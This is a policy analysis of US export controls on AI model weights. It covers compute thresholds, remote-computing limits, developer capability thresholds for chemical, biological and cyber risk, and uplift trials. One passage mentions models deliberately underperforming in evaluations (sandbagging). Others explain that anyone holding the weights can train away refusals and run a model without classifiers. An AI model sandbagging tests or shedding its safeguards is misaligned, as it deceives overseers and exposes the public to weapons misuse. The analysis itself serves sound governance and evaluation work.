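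BIS based its decision not to set the threshold lower on the market in early 2025, and its decision not to set it higher on a forecast about models that hardly existed yet. It named no harmful task that requires a model trained with 10^26 operations, and even acknowledged that models below the threshold had "shown concerning capabilities". The threshold therefore reflected what the government could still withhold much more than what a weapons programme would need.

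The number was also familiar from an October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report to the government at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 to decide which developers have extra safety duties, not who needs an export licence.

### Classifying a model

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

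*6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25*

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so a closed model with the same figures would not have needed a licence under the entry. The entry did not cover Llama's weights anyway, because Meta had published them.

The formula needs more care for a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and the model uses only 50 billion parameters for each token. Counting all the parameters gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, but the computers perform about 6 × 10^24, which is far below it. The entry's threshold is measured in operations, so the lower figure should be the right one.

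A company that trained an open model further could keep its version private without a licence, up to a limit. The entry sets this limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations "defined in Note 2", whichever is higher, although the introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25. The entry has two notes numbered 2, and the relevant one is probably the note that describes R.

The allowance would have made no difference for Llama 3.1 405B. A company would have had to train it on about 25 trillion more tokens, adding 6.2 × 10^25 operations, to reach a total of 10^26. The allowance matters only for an open model already trained with more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

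Suppose instead that somebody publishes a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its total is 1.2 × 10^26. If R is also 1.2 × 10^26, the allowance is

*the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × (1.2 × 10^26) = 3 × 10^25 operations*

At six operations per parameter for each token, the allowance was five trillion tokens. A company could have trained the model privately on four trillion more tokens without a licence, but not on six trillion. Closed models had no such allowance, so a fairly small round of fine-tuning would have pushed a closed model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations over the threshold.

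BIS also specified how to count operations for models trained on the output of other models, a practice known as distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data to the model's total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations spent on training it.

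For example, a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and six trillion of the tokens come from its own unpublished model with a trillion parameters. If it trained that larger model on 15 trillion tokens, the total is

| Part of the count | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Generating six trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Training the large model | 9.0 × 10^25 |
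| Total | 1.26 × 10^26 |

The small model would need a licence, although most of the operations counted were not spent training it. If the large model's weights were public, the total would be 3.6 × 10^25. If only one trillion of the tokens came from the large model, neither extra item would count and the total would be 2.4 × 10^25. A developer could therefore change a model's legal status by reducing the share of generated data from 11% to 9%, probably with little effect on what the model can do.

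The rule would have been hardest to apply to a company that trained on the outputs of a rival's closed model. The company would have had to add that model's training compute, which the rival usually keeps secret, to its own.

### Foreign-made weights and the licensing policy

BIS claimed authority over weights trained abroad if the data centre used advanced chips subject to US jurisdiction. A French company that trained a closed model above the threshold in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed to consider US law before sending the weights to Brazil. Training the model further on other chips would not have removed the weights from US jurisdiction. BIS reasoned that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. The rule did not apply to models trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction.

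Officials would have started from a presumption of denial for any recipient headquartered outside the United States and its 18 partners. BIS was strict partly because a single diversion could cause extreme harm, since nobody could recall the weights from a terrorist group that obtained them. The other reason was that a holder of the weights can remove safeguards more easily than someone who uses the model over a network. BIS put no new restriction on network access, so customers abroad could have kept using the same models.

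Recipients headquartered in the partner countries could receive weights without a licence, and store them anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries, if they met security conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of most of the amendments, includes these conditions. Recipients had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how much data could leave through each connection to them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the recipient had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface. For a model with two terabytes of weights, this restriction would apply to any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes a second.

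The deemed export rule hardly applied to these weights. Permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could handle them without a licence, whatever their nationality. This spared the laboratories a serious recruitment problem, but left them to deal with the risk that their own staff would steal the weights.

### Never enforced

Exporters were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. That month BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026. BIS kept some parts of the rule that concern chips.

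The rule's removal is weak evidence about whether 10^26 was a sensible threshold for weights, because much of the opposition was about chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, for example, objected that the rule covered mainstream computing products and older chips in wide use. SIA (2025) called BIS's claim to have left most AI technology alone "simply incorrect". The rule was also never enforced, so there is no record of how exporters would have counted their operations or how officials would have checked those counts.

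### Twelve million units of remote computing

The rule that removed 4E091 regulates access to computing power. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China.

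*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), now requires suppliers and data centres to have a licence to give such customers more than 12 million units. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The limit also applies to chips already installed if the data centre takes on new customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that renting out capacity to train models that will go to a restricted company counts too. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

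BIS may have trouble defending the rule in court. It previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS also supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such services, apparently believing it needed the legislation. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls that position contestable.

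An H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 of them. Dividing 12 million by 16 gives their combined speed on 16-bit numbers, which is 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their rated speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, which gives

*7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations a year*

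At that rate, a company would need four years to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B and more than ten to reach 10^26 operations. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve those times. The limit therefore prevents a company from training one of the largest models on rented chips without a licence.

It doesn't prevent more efficient projects. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3, its December 2024 model, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The same training would take about five months on 760 H100s. A company could also start from an open-weight model and spend the whole year's computing on further training, which would still use less than half of the 2.5 × 10^25 operations that BIS treated in 2025 as a relatively small addition.

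Running a trained model takes even less. The weights of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes each fill the memory of 25 H100s, so 760 chips could hold up to 30 copies. A weapons programme that has obtained a model and only wants its advice needs one copy, so 12 million units is much too high as a sufficiency threshold for using a model.

BIS's general explanation is that the rule concerns computing "that can be used for training or running" advanced models. Its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. It describes the aim as stopping companies from getting round the existing chip controls, without deriving the figure. The 2025 rule offers some points of comparison:

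| Total processing performance | H100s | Operations a year at 40% | How BIS described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 760 | 9.5 × 10^24 | A "significant volume" of remote computing (2026) |
| 26.9 million | 1,700 | 2.1 × 10^25 | A low amount for one customer to buy in a year (2025) |
| 633 million | 40,000 | 5.0 × 10^26 | About a generation behind the leading clusters of early 2025 |
| 4,273 million | 270,000 | 3.4 × 10^27 | About a generation behind those expected at the end of 2026 |

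In 2025 BIS thought that 26.9 million units a year presented no significant security risk, but in 2026 it treated 12 million, less than half of that, as significant. Part of the difference is that the earlier figure never applied to Chinese companies. Even so, 12 million units is under 0.3% of what BIS had expected a cluster one generation behind to have by the end of 2026. If the purpose is to keep Chinese companies from training leading models, the limit could be many times higher. The low figure makes more sense as the point at which officials want to examine a customer, which would fit with reviewing applications case by case.

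A customer could also rent just under the limit from each of several unlinked data centres. This would help it run many copies of a model, but would help much less with a single large training run, because the chips in such a run have to exchange data constantly.

### The case for counting compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the early case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Their main practical argument is that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test what a model does only once the model exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security similarly argued that developers of large models set a compute budget at the outset. An exporter can therefore know years ahead that a planned model will need a licence.

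Nobody reaches 10^26 operations by accident. At 40% of rated speed, that takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, or roughly 32,000 chips running for three months, and costs about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. University groups and small companies would never have to consider the rule. A project of that size is also hard to hide from the suppliers of chips and electricity. BIS relied on this visibility when it told cloud companies to treat a large training run for certain foreign-owned customers as a warning sign.

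Training compute is harder to check once the model exists. An inspector with a weights file can see how many parameters the model has, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on, so a model with 400 billion parameters could be on either side of the threshold. The inspector would need records from the developer or the cloud company, and a foreign developer with its own data centre might provide neither.

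BIS also called compute a "reasonable proxy" for capability, because for a given architecture more training compute usually produces a better model. Heim and Koessler recommended using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, but advised against using it alone to decide what restrictions a model should face. Entry 4E091 came close to doing that, since applications to export a model above the threshold to most of the world faced a presumption of denial without any test of what the model could do.

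### What the count misses

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. Better data, better training methods and more compute when the model is used can all improve a model with little change in its training compute.

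Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is newer and generally stronger. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stages after the main training run that teach a model to reason through problems and follow instructions. Epoch's conclusion rests on estimates because OpenAI doesn't publish its compute figures. If it is correct, a compute threshold set between the two models would control the weaker one and leave the stronger one uncontrolled.

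Compute can still be a useful measure despite one such pair. Epoch AI expected the fall in compute to be temporary, because developers would return to larger runs once they had scaled up post-training. The entry also counted post-training operations, so the total would have reflected how much compute post-training used, though not how effective it was.

The entry ignored computing at the time of use. Suppose that a model solves a programming task 20% of the time, and that the user can check whether the program works. With ten independent attempts the chance of at least one success is

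*1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%*

If a user uses ten times as much compute to run a model, the model's training compute doesn't change. A threshold on weights can't take this into account, because the exporter doesn't know how much compute the eventual user will have.

The same trend makes controls on chips and remote computing more important. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), pointed out that stolen weights are worth less to a thief with few chips if the best results need a great deal of computing for each answer. A limit on remote computing would then make a stolen model less useful, even though it can't prevent the theft. This applies less to someone who needs only a few good answers and can wait for them.

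Specialised models are another gap. BIS's own example of a dangerous model was one that was trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences and might help non-experts design weapons. Such models usually take far less compute to train than a leading general-purpose model, so most would have been well below 10^26.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will have exceeded 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. For 2027, BIS planned to let some approved operators outside the partner countries have 5,064 million units of processing performance, which it again considered about a generation behind the leading clusters. At 40% of rated speed, that hardware could perform 10^26 operations in nine days. BIS would have required those operators to get permission before training models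 above the threshold, but by then 10^26 operations would no longer have distinguished the most advanced models.

Officials could raise the compute threshold on a schedule or define it as a fraction of the largest training run so far. Either method would keep the list of controlled models short, but officials still wouldn't know whether the models they removed from the list were already good enough to help with a weapon. The largest training run can grow tenfold without making an older model any less useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

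## Setting a threshold for weights by tested capability

Officials could test what people can do with a model, rather than count the operations used to train it, and control the weights if the model brings people too close to building a weapon. A small model trained on biological data might then need a licence, while a much larger one that helps nobody build a weapon would not.

The large developers already set thresholds like this for themselves. Under the "if-then" principle in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company should add stricter safeguards, for instance against misuse and theft of the weights, if a model passes a certain level of capability. Under these company policies, a model that passes a threshold is usually released once it has more protection. An export rule could borrow the definitions and tests but would need its own consequences for passing a threshold.

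### Who, with what, and compared with what

Officials would first name the user and the weapon, because a model that is decisive for a science graduate may be useless to a beginner and unnecessary for a state laboratory. They would then list the tools such a user already has. Testers would give the same project, or a harmless stand-in for it, to two groups of similar people, one with the model and one without. The difference between the groups is the uplift:

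*uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it*

Suppose that tests of one model gave these invented results:

| User | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1% | 5% |
| Science graduate | 10% | 55% |
| State laboratory | 80% | 90% |

A usefulness standard might control any model that at least doubles somebody's chance of success, as this one does for the beginner and the graduate. A sufficiency standard might control a model only if it raises somebody's chance from below 50% to above it, which this one does only for the graduate. The beginner still fails 19 times out of 20 with the model, and the state laboratory didn't need it.

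The sufficiency standard seems better suited to a single programme that a government is trying to stop, and it can mislead when there are many possible users. If a hundred beginners try, the model raises the expected number of successes from one to five. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, that increase may matter more than whether any one beginner is likely to succeed. Officials would have to consider the size of the harm when setting the threshold, because experiments alone can't determine where it should be.

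The baseline for comparison needs as much care as the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets its threshold for helping novices with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. With a fixed baseline, a model can cross the threshold even if it adds only a little to the one before. But a licence can withhold only what the buyer can't get elsewhere. Suppose a user's chance of success is 10% with the tools of 2021, 50% with the best model anyone can download today, and 55% with a new closed model. The new model adds 45 points to the 2021 figure, but withholding it would lower the user's chance by only 5 points. Officials therefore need the old baseline to judge whether the model is dangerous and the current one to judge whether a licence would do any good, much as Goodman and colleagues used an upper and a lower bound for computers.

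### The lines that developers have drawn

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of these weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team could do the whole job without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

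OpenAI sets a High and a Critical capability level in each field it tracks. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level makes existing kinds of severe harm significantly more likely, while one at the Critical level could open up "unprecedented new pathways" to such harm. The cyber definitions refer to zero-day exploits, which are attacks through flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

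| Line | User | What the model must do | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Person with a basic technical background | Help significantly with a known weapon | Usefulness |
| CB-2 | Well-resourced team | Replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon | Sufficiency, for expertise |
| High, biology and chemistry | Novice | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a known threat | Mostly usefulness |
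| Critical, biology and chemistry | Expert, or no human | Enable a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the technical work unaided | Sufficiency |
| High, cyber | Not stated | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Mostly usefulness |
| Critical, cyber | No human after the goal is set | Produce zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems, or carry out a novel attack | Sufficiency |

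Two of these are hard to classify. OpenAI's High level for biology uses both "assistance", which suggests usefulness, and "enables", which suggests sufficiency, so a tester who stressed "enables" would set the threshold higher. The High level for cyber includes automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target, which would be sufficient for that attack. CB-2, like the Department of Defense's 1998 list, is a sufficiency standard in a limited sense, because it covers one ingredient.

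The choice of standard affected how Anthropic classified Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and could probably speed up expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. It still judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, though it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The model was weak at producing new ideas and recovering from serious errors, so Anthropic concluded that it did not replace most kinds of world-class expertise.

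The same findings would have been hard to reconcile with that result under an earlier wording of CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial copy, gives the test as whether a model could "significantly help threat actors", a standard of usefulness. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas' record of changes in company policies, the earlier text referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and version 3.3 replaced this with a test of whether a model could substitute for specialists. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. The change appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, twelve days before the card for Mythos 5.

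There is a fair case for the new wording, since almost any good model will eventually help an expert significantly, and a threshold that every model crosses cannot distinguish between them. But the revision moved the threshold from helping an expert to replacing one, which is a large change for an export rule. A company can make that change by editing its policy, while a government would have to amend a regulation and explain why.

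Cyber was the first area in which an OpenAI model reached the company's Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had met the threshold. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of exploit development. Because it might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. This evidence fits a sufficiency standard because the model did the work itself.

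Two days later OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections and restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, as explained in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A model found to be Critical could therefore still be offered for public use over a network. It would be strange if its weights could also be sent abroad, where OpenAI could no longer operate those protections.

### What the trials have found

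*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading mid-2025 AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt practical tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

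The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI models cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The detailed results showed signs of a modest benefit. People with the AI models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. On one basic task, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 steps, and the group with the models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated the improvement on a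 typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn tacit skills more easily by watching someone than by reading.

Anthropic's trials with Mythos 5 a year later used more skilled people and asked them to write plans. In one, seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. The model gave significant uplift, but the plans had practical gaps that it could not close. In another, five teams of three planned a biological attack and reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Mythos 5's result on a virology exam that includes images was much more alarming. It scored 56%, while experts averaged 22%.

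Anthropic considered the result of a defensive exercise in plant biology the strongest single sign of CB-2 capability. Three teams included a specialist in the field, three included a general microbiologist, and every team had an expert in using AI models. Two of the three general teams outperformed all three specialist teams. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours, and outside experts estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

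Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With six teams the evidence is thin. If all six were equally good and their ranking came down to luck, general teams would take the top two places with a chance of

*3/6 × 2/5 = 20%*

That is roughly what one would expect if specialist knowledge no longer mattered, but it doesn't show that the model was the reason. No team worked without the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. The graders also estimated the time saved rather than measuring it.

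Testers can measure a model's cyber capability without a human participant. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, attack a simulated network, or cyber range. The model completed 3 of 10 runs at first and 6 of 10 later. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 7% to 65% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second. If the model's true success rate had been 45% both times, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

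The first completed run still shows that the model can do the whole task. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not care much whether the success rate is 30% or 60%. At 30%, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. But a real network might be harder to attack than the simulated one, and its owners might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

### When a model appears safe

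A trial like Hong and colleagues' can fail to find uplift because it is too small. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, and the real rates were so much lower that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

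*n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

By this calculation, detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 317 people in each group, or four times as many as took part. At 156 hours each, they would spend nearly 100,000 hours in the laboratory in total.

Trials on that scale can't keep up with new models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Four months later, Anthropic released a model that it considered close to the CB-2 line. Hong and colleagues also warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

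Officials could learn more from a small trial by counting the steps that people complete, as Hong and colleagues did, because this can reveal a difference even if few people finish the whole task. They should also decide beforehand what to do with an unclear result. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of a beginner's chance of success. A government that controls a model only when testers have shown that it meets the threshold would have released the mid-2025 models, because the measured ratio was below 1. A government that releases a model only when testers have ruled out a doubling would have controlled them, because the interval reaches 2.62. If the threshold were a tripling, both governments would have released them.

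Developers already lean towards caution when they are unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it finds it hard to be fully confident that the model has them. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on that basis it tightened the protection of the weights and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. That was on 7 August, 25 days before it settled whether Astra had reached that level.

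Testers can also miss abilities that a model has. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Anthropic found that its chemists with more expertise got more from Mythos 5, and it expected better software around the model to fix some of its recurring faults. A score can also fall for reasons unrelated to danger. On one long virology test, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below an older model's 0.82, partly because it gave shorter answers and skipped details that earned marks. A model might also deliberately do badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's approach is to find a way of testing that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit.

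The best way to test weights is to use the model as a capable recipient would. Testers should switch off its safeguards, work with skilled users, and train it further on relevant material, since anyone who holds the weights can do the same. This may overstate what an untrained terrorist would achieve, but it is about right for a state, which can hire the engineers.

### Safeguards and stolen weights

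Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests in cyber, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's consumer products, those requests go to a weaker model by default. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, without some of those safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Anyone who stole the weights behind either product would have the stronger one, even though customers see two products with very different abilities.

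Developers build part of a model's protection into its weights by training it to refuse disallowed requests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of such requests in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and can run it without the developer's classifiers and monitors. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring Astra takes about 20% extra computing, which a thief would not need.

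An export threshold should therefore depend on what the model can do without safeguards. In its June assessment, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think that such states were making this a priority. A licence requirement doesn't directly stop theft, but officials could use its conditions to limit where copies exist and require holders to guard them well.

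The loss of safeguards also supports BIS's 2025 decision not to control network access to models, because a developer that still holds the weights can cut off a customer, fix a weak classifier or withdraw a model.

### Testing before the model is finished

A developer can estimate training compute before it can test a model's capabilities, but this matters less for an export licence than for a rule on training, because the developer can wait for test results before sending the weights abroad. The harder cases are theft during training and a developer that wants to use a data centre or research staff in another country from the start.

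Developers can test a model before it is finished. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates models and safeguards during research, before employees use a model for practical work, and before outside release, with a safety review at each step. An early snapshot can be much weaker than the finished model, so a good result halfway through training is provisional.

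Independence is a harder problem to solve. The companies write the definitions, run most of the tests and judge their own products' results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework sets thresholds without discussing the details of the tests. Another commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, questions whether the company set its High level for cyber too high. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, according to Constantin.

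Outsiders have difficulty checking a company's conclusions even when it publishes a good deal. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1, the next version, also fell short of CB-2, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes how much that conclusion depends on labor-intensive evaluations, which an outsider can't repeat as easily as an automated test. A government laboratory could repeat them if it had access to the model and enough qualified people, and it could also use classified information about weapons that a company's testers may not see.

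### A rule in two stages

Compute and capability thresholds can make up for each other's weaknesses. Heim and Koessler advise using compute as a first filter, which suggests a rule where officials count operations to choose which models to test, then license the weights based on the results.

A developer would notify the government before a training run above a set number of operations, and the weights would need a licence until testers had examined them. Because crossing this number would lead only to a test, it could be lower than the 2025 rule's 10^26, perhaps the 10^25 at which the EU imposes extra duties. Models trained on biological sequences would need a much lower number. Officials would also need the power to order tests of any model that seemed dangerous for its size, or developers would have a reason to stop just below the number.

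OpenAI has proposed another possible filter. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late November 2026, it recommends basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

*perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)*

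A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. But OpenAI proposed no number. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Perplexity might help officials choose models to test, but it doesn't measure anyone's chance of making a weapon.

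In the second stage, testers would begin with automated tests and go on to trials with people only if those left real doubt. The results could lead to four outcomes:

| Result without safeguards | Treatment of the weights |
|---|---|
| Testers rule out that the model reaches the line | No licence |
| The model reaches the line and no published model does | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| The model reaches the line but a published model does too | No licence on this ground |
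| The result is unclear | Licence for a fixed period while testing continues |

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar structure. It allowed the company to deploy or store a model if the model's abilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if the company had put the stricter safeguards in place and done a follow-up assessment. The third row of the table corrects an oddity in the 2025 rule, which compared open and closed models by their training compute. Officials would instead compare what the models let people do.

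Testers couldn't run a large trial for every model, but once they have cleared one, they could also clear another that does no better on the automated tests. Anthropic already reasons this way about the risk of automated research. For two of its models it relied on the result for a more capable predecessor, while Mythos 5 needed a new assessment. This approach assumes that automated tests rank models in the same order as practical trials would. Hong and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because the models they used did well on biology benchmarks but made little measurable difference in the laboratory.

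Exporters would be less certain whether a model is controlled than if they could check a data sheet. The government could restore some of that certainty by issuing a written classification for each model that the developer and its customers could rely on until a stated date. Officials would have to publish the user, weapon, baseline and threshold that define the standard, but could keep the test questions secret so that nobody could train a model to fail them. Developers would then know the standard before they trained a model, unlike in June 2026, when the United States restricted particular models without publishing a threshold.

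The rule would also have to close the gap left by the exemption for published information. Officials would have to require testing before any model above the compute filter is first published, because it would be too late to find out afterward that the model exceeded the capability threshold.

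## Controlling a model without a published threshold: the US order of June 2026

The US government restricted two AI models in June 2026 without publishing a threshold. It used an is-informed letter, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it, with no public notice or comment. BIS had used the same tool in April 2025 to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its filing to investors is the only public record of that letter, according to National Law Review. Sales resumed in July 2025, again without a public document.

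### From 12 June to 1 July

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the partners were to use Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 that Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before releasing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including foreign staff in its own offices. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

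Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The partners on an attached list no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. The letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5 without a licence but not Fable 5, which has the same weights and more safeguards. Officials may have worried more about unvetted users of the weaker product than about vetted users of the stronger one. Even so, the restriction depended on a product's name and its users, not on any technical threshold.

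Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a third letter on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

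Fable 5 returned on 1 July. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) reported on 24 June that it was already back, with nationality checks, but Anthropic's dates contradict this. In July, National Law Review described Mythos 5 as still limited to approved US institutions, although Commerce had lifted the controls on it. Both can be true because Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public and was still working with the government on which other partners to admit.

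### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b), the rule on diversion to foreign military intelligence.

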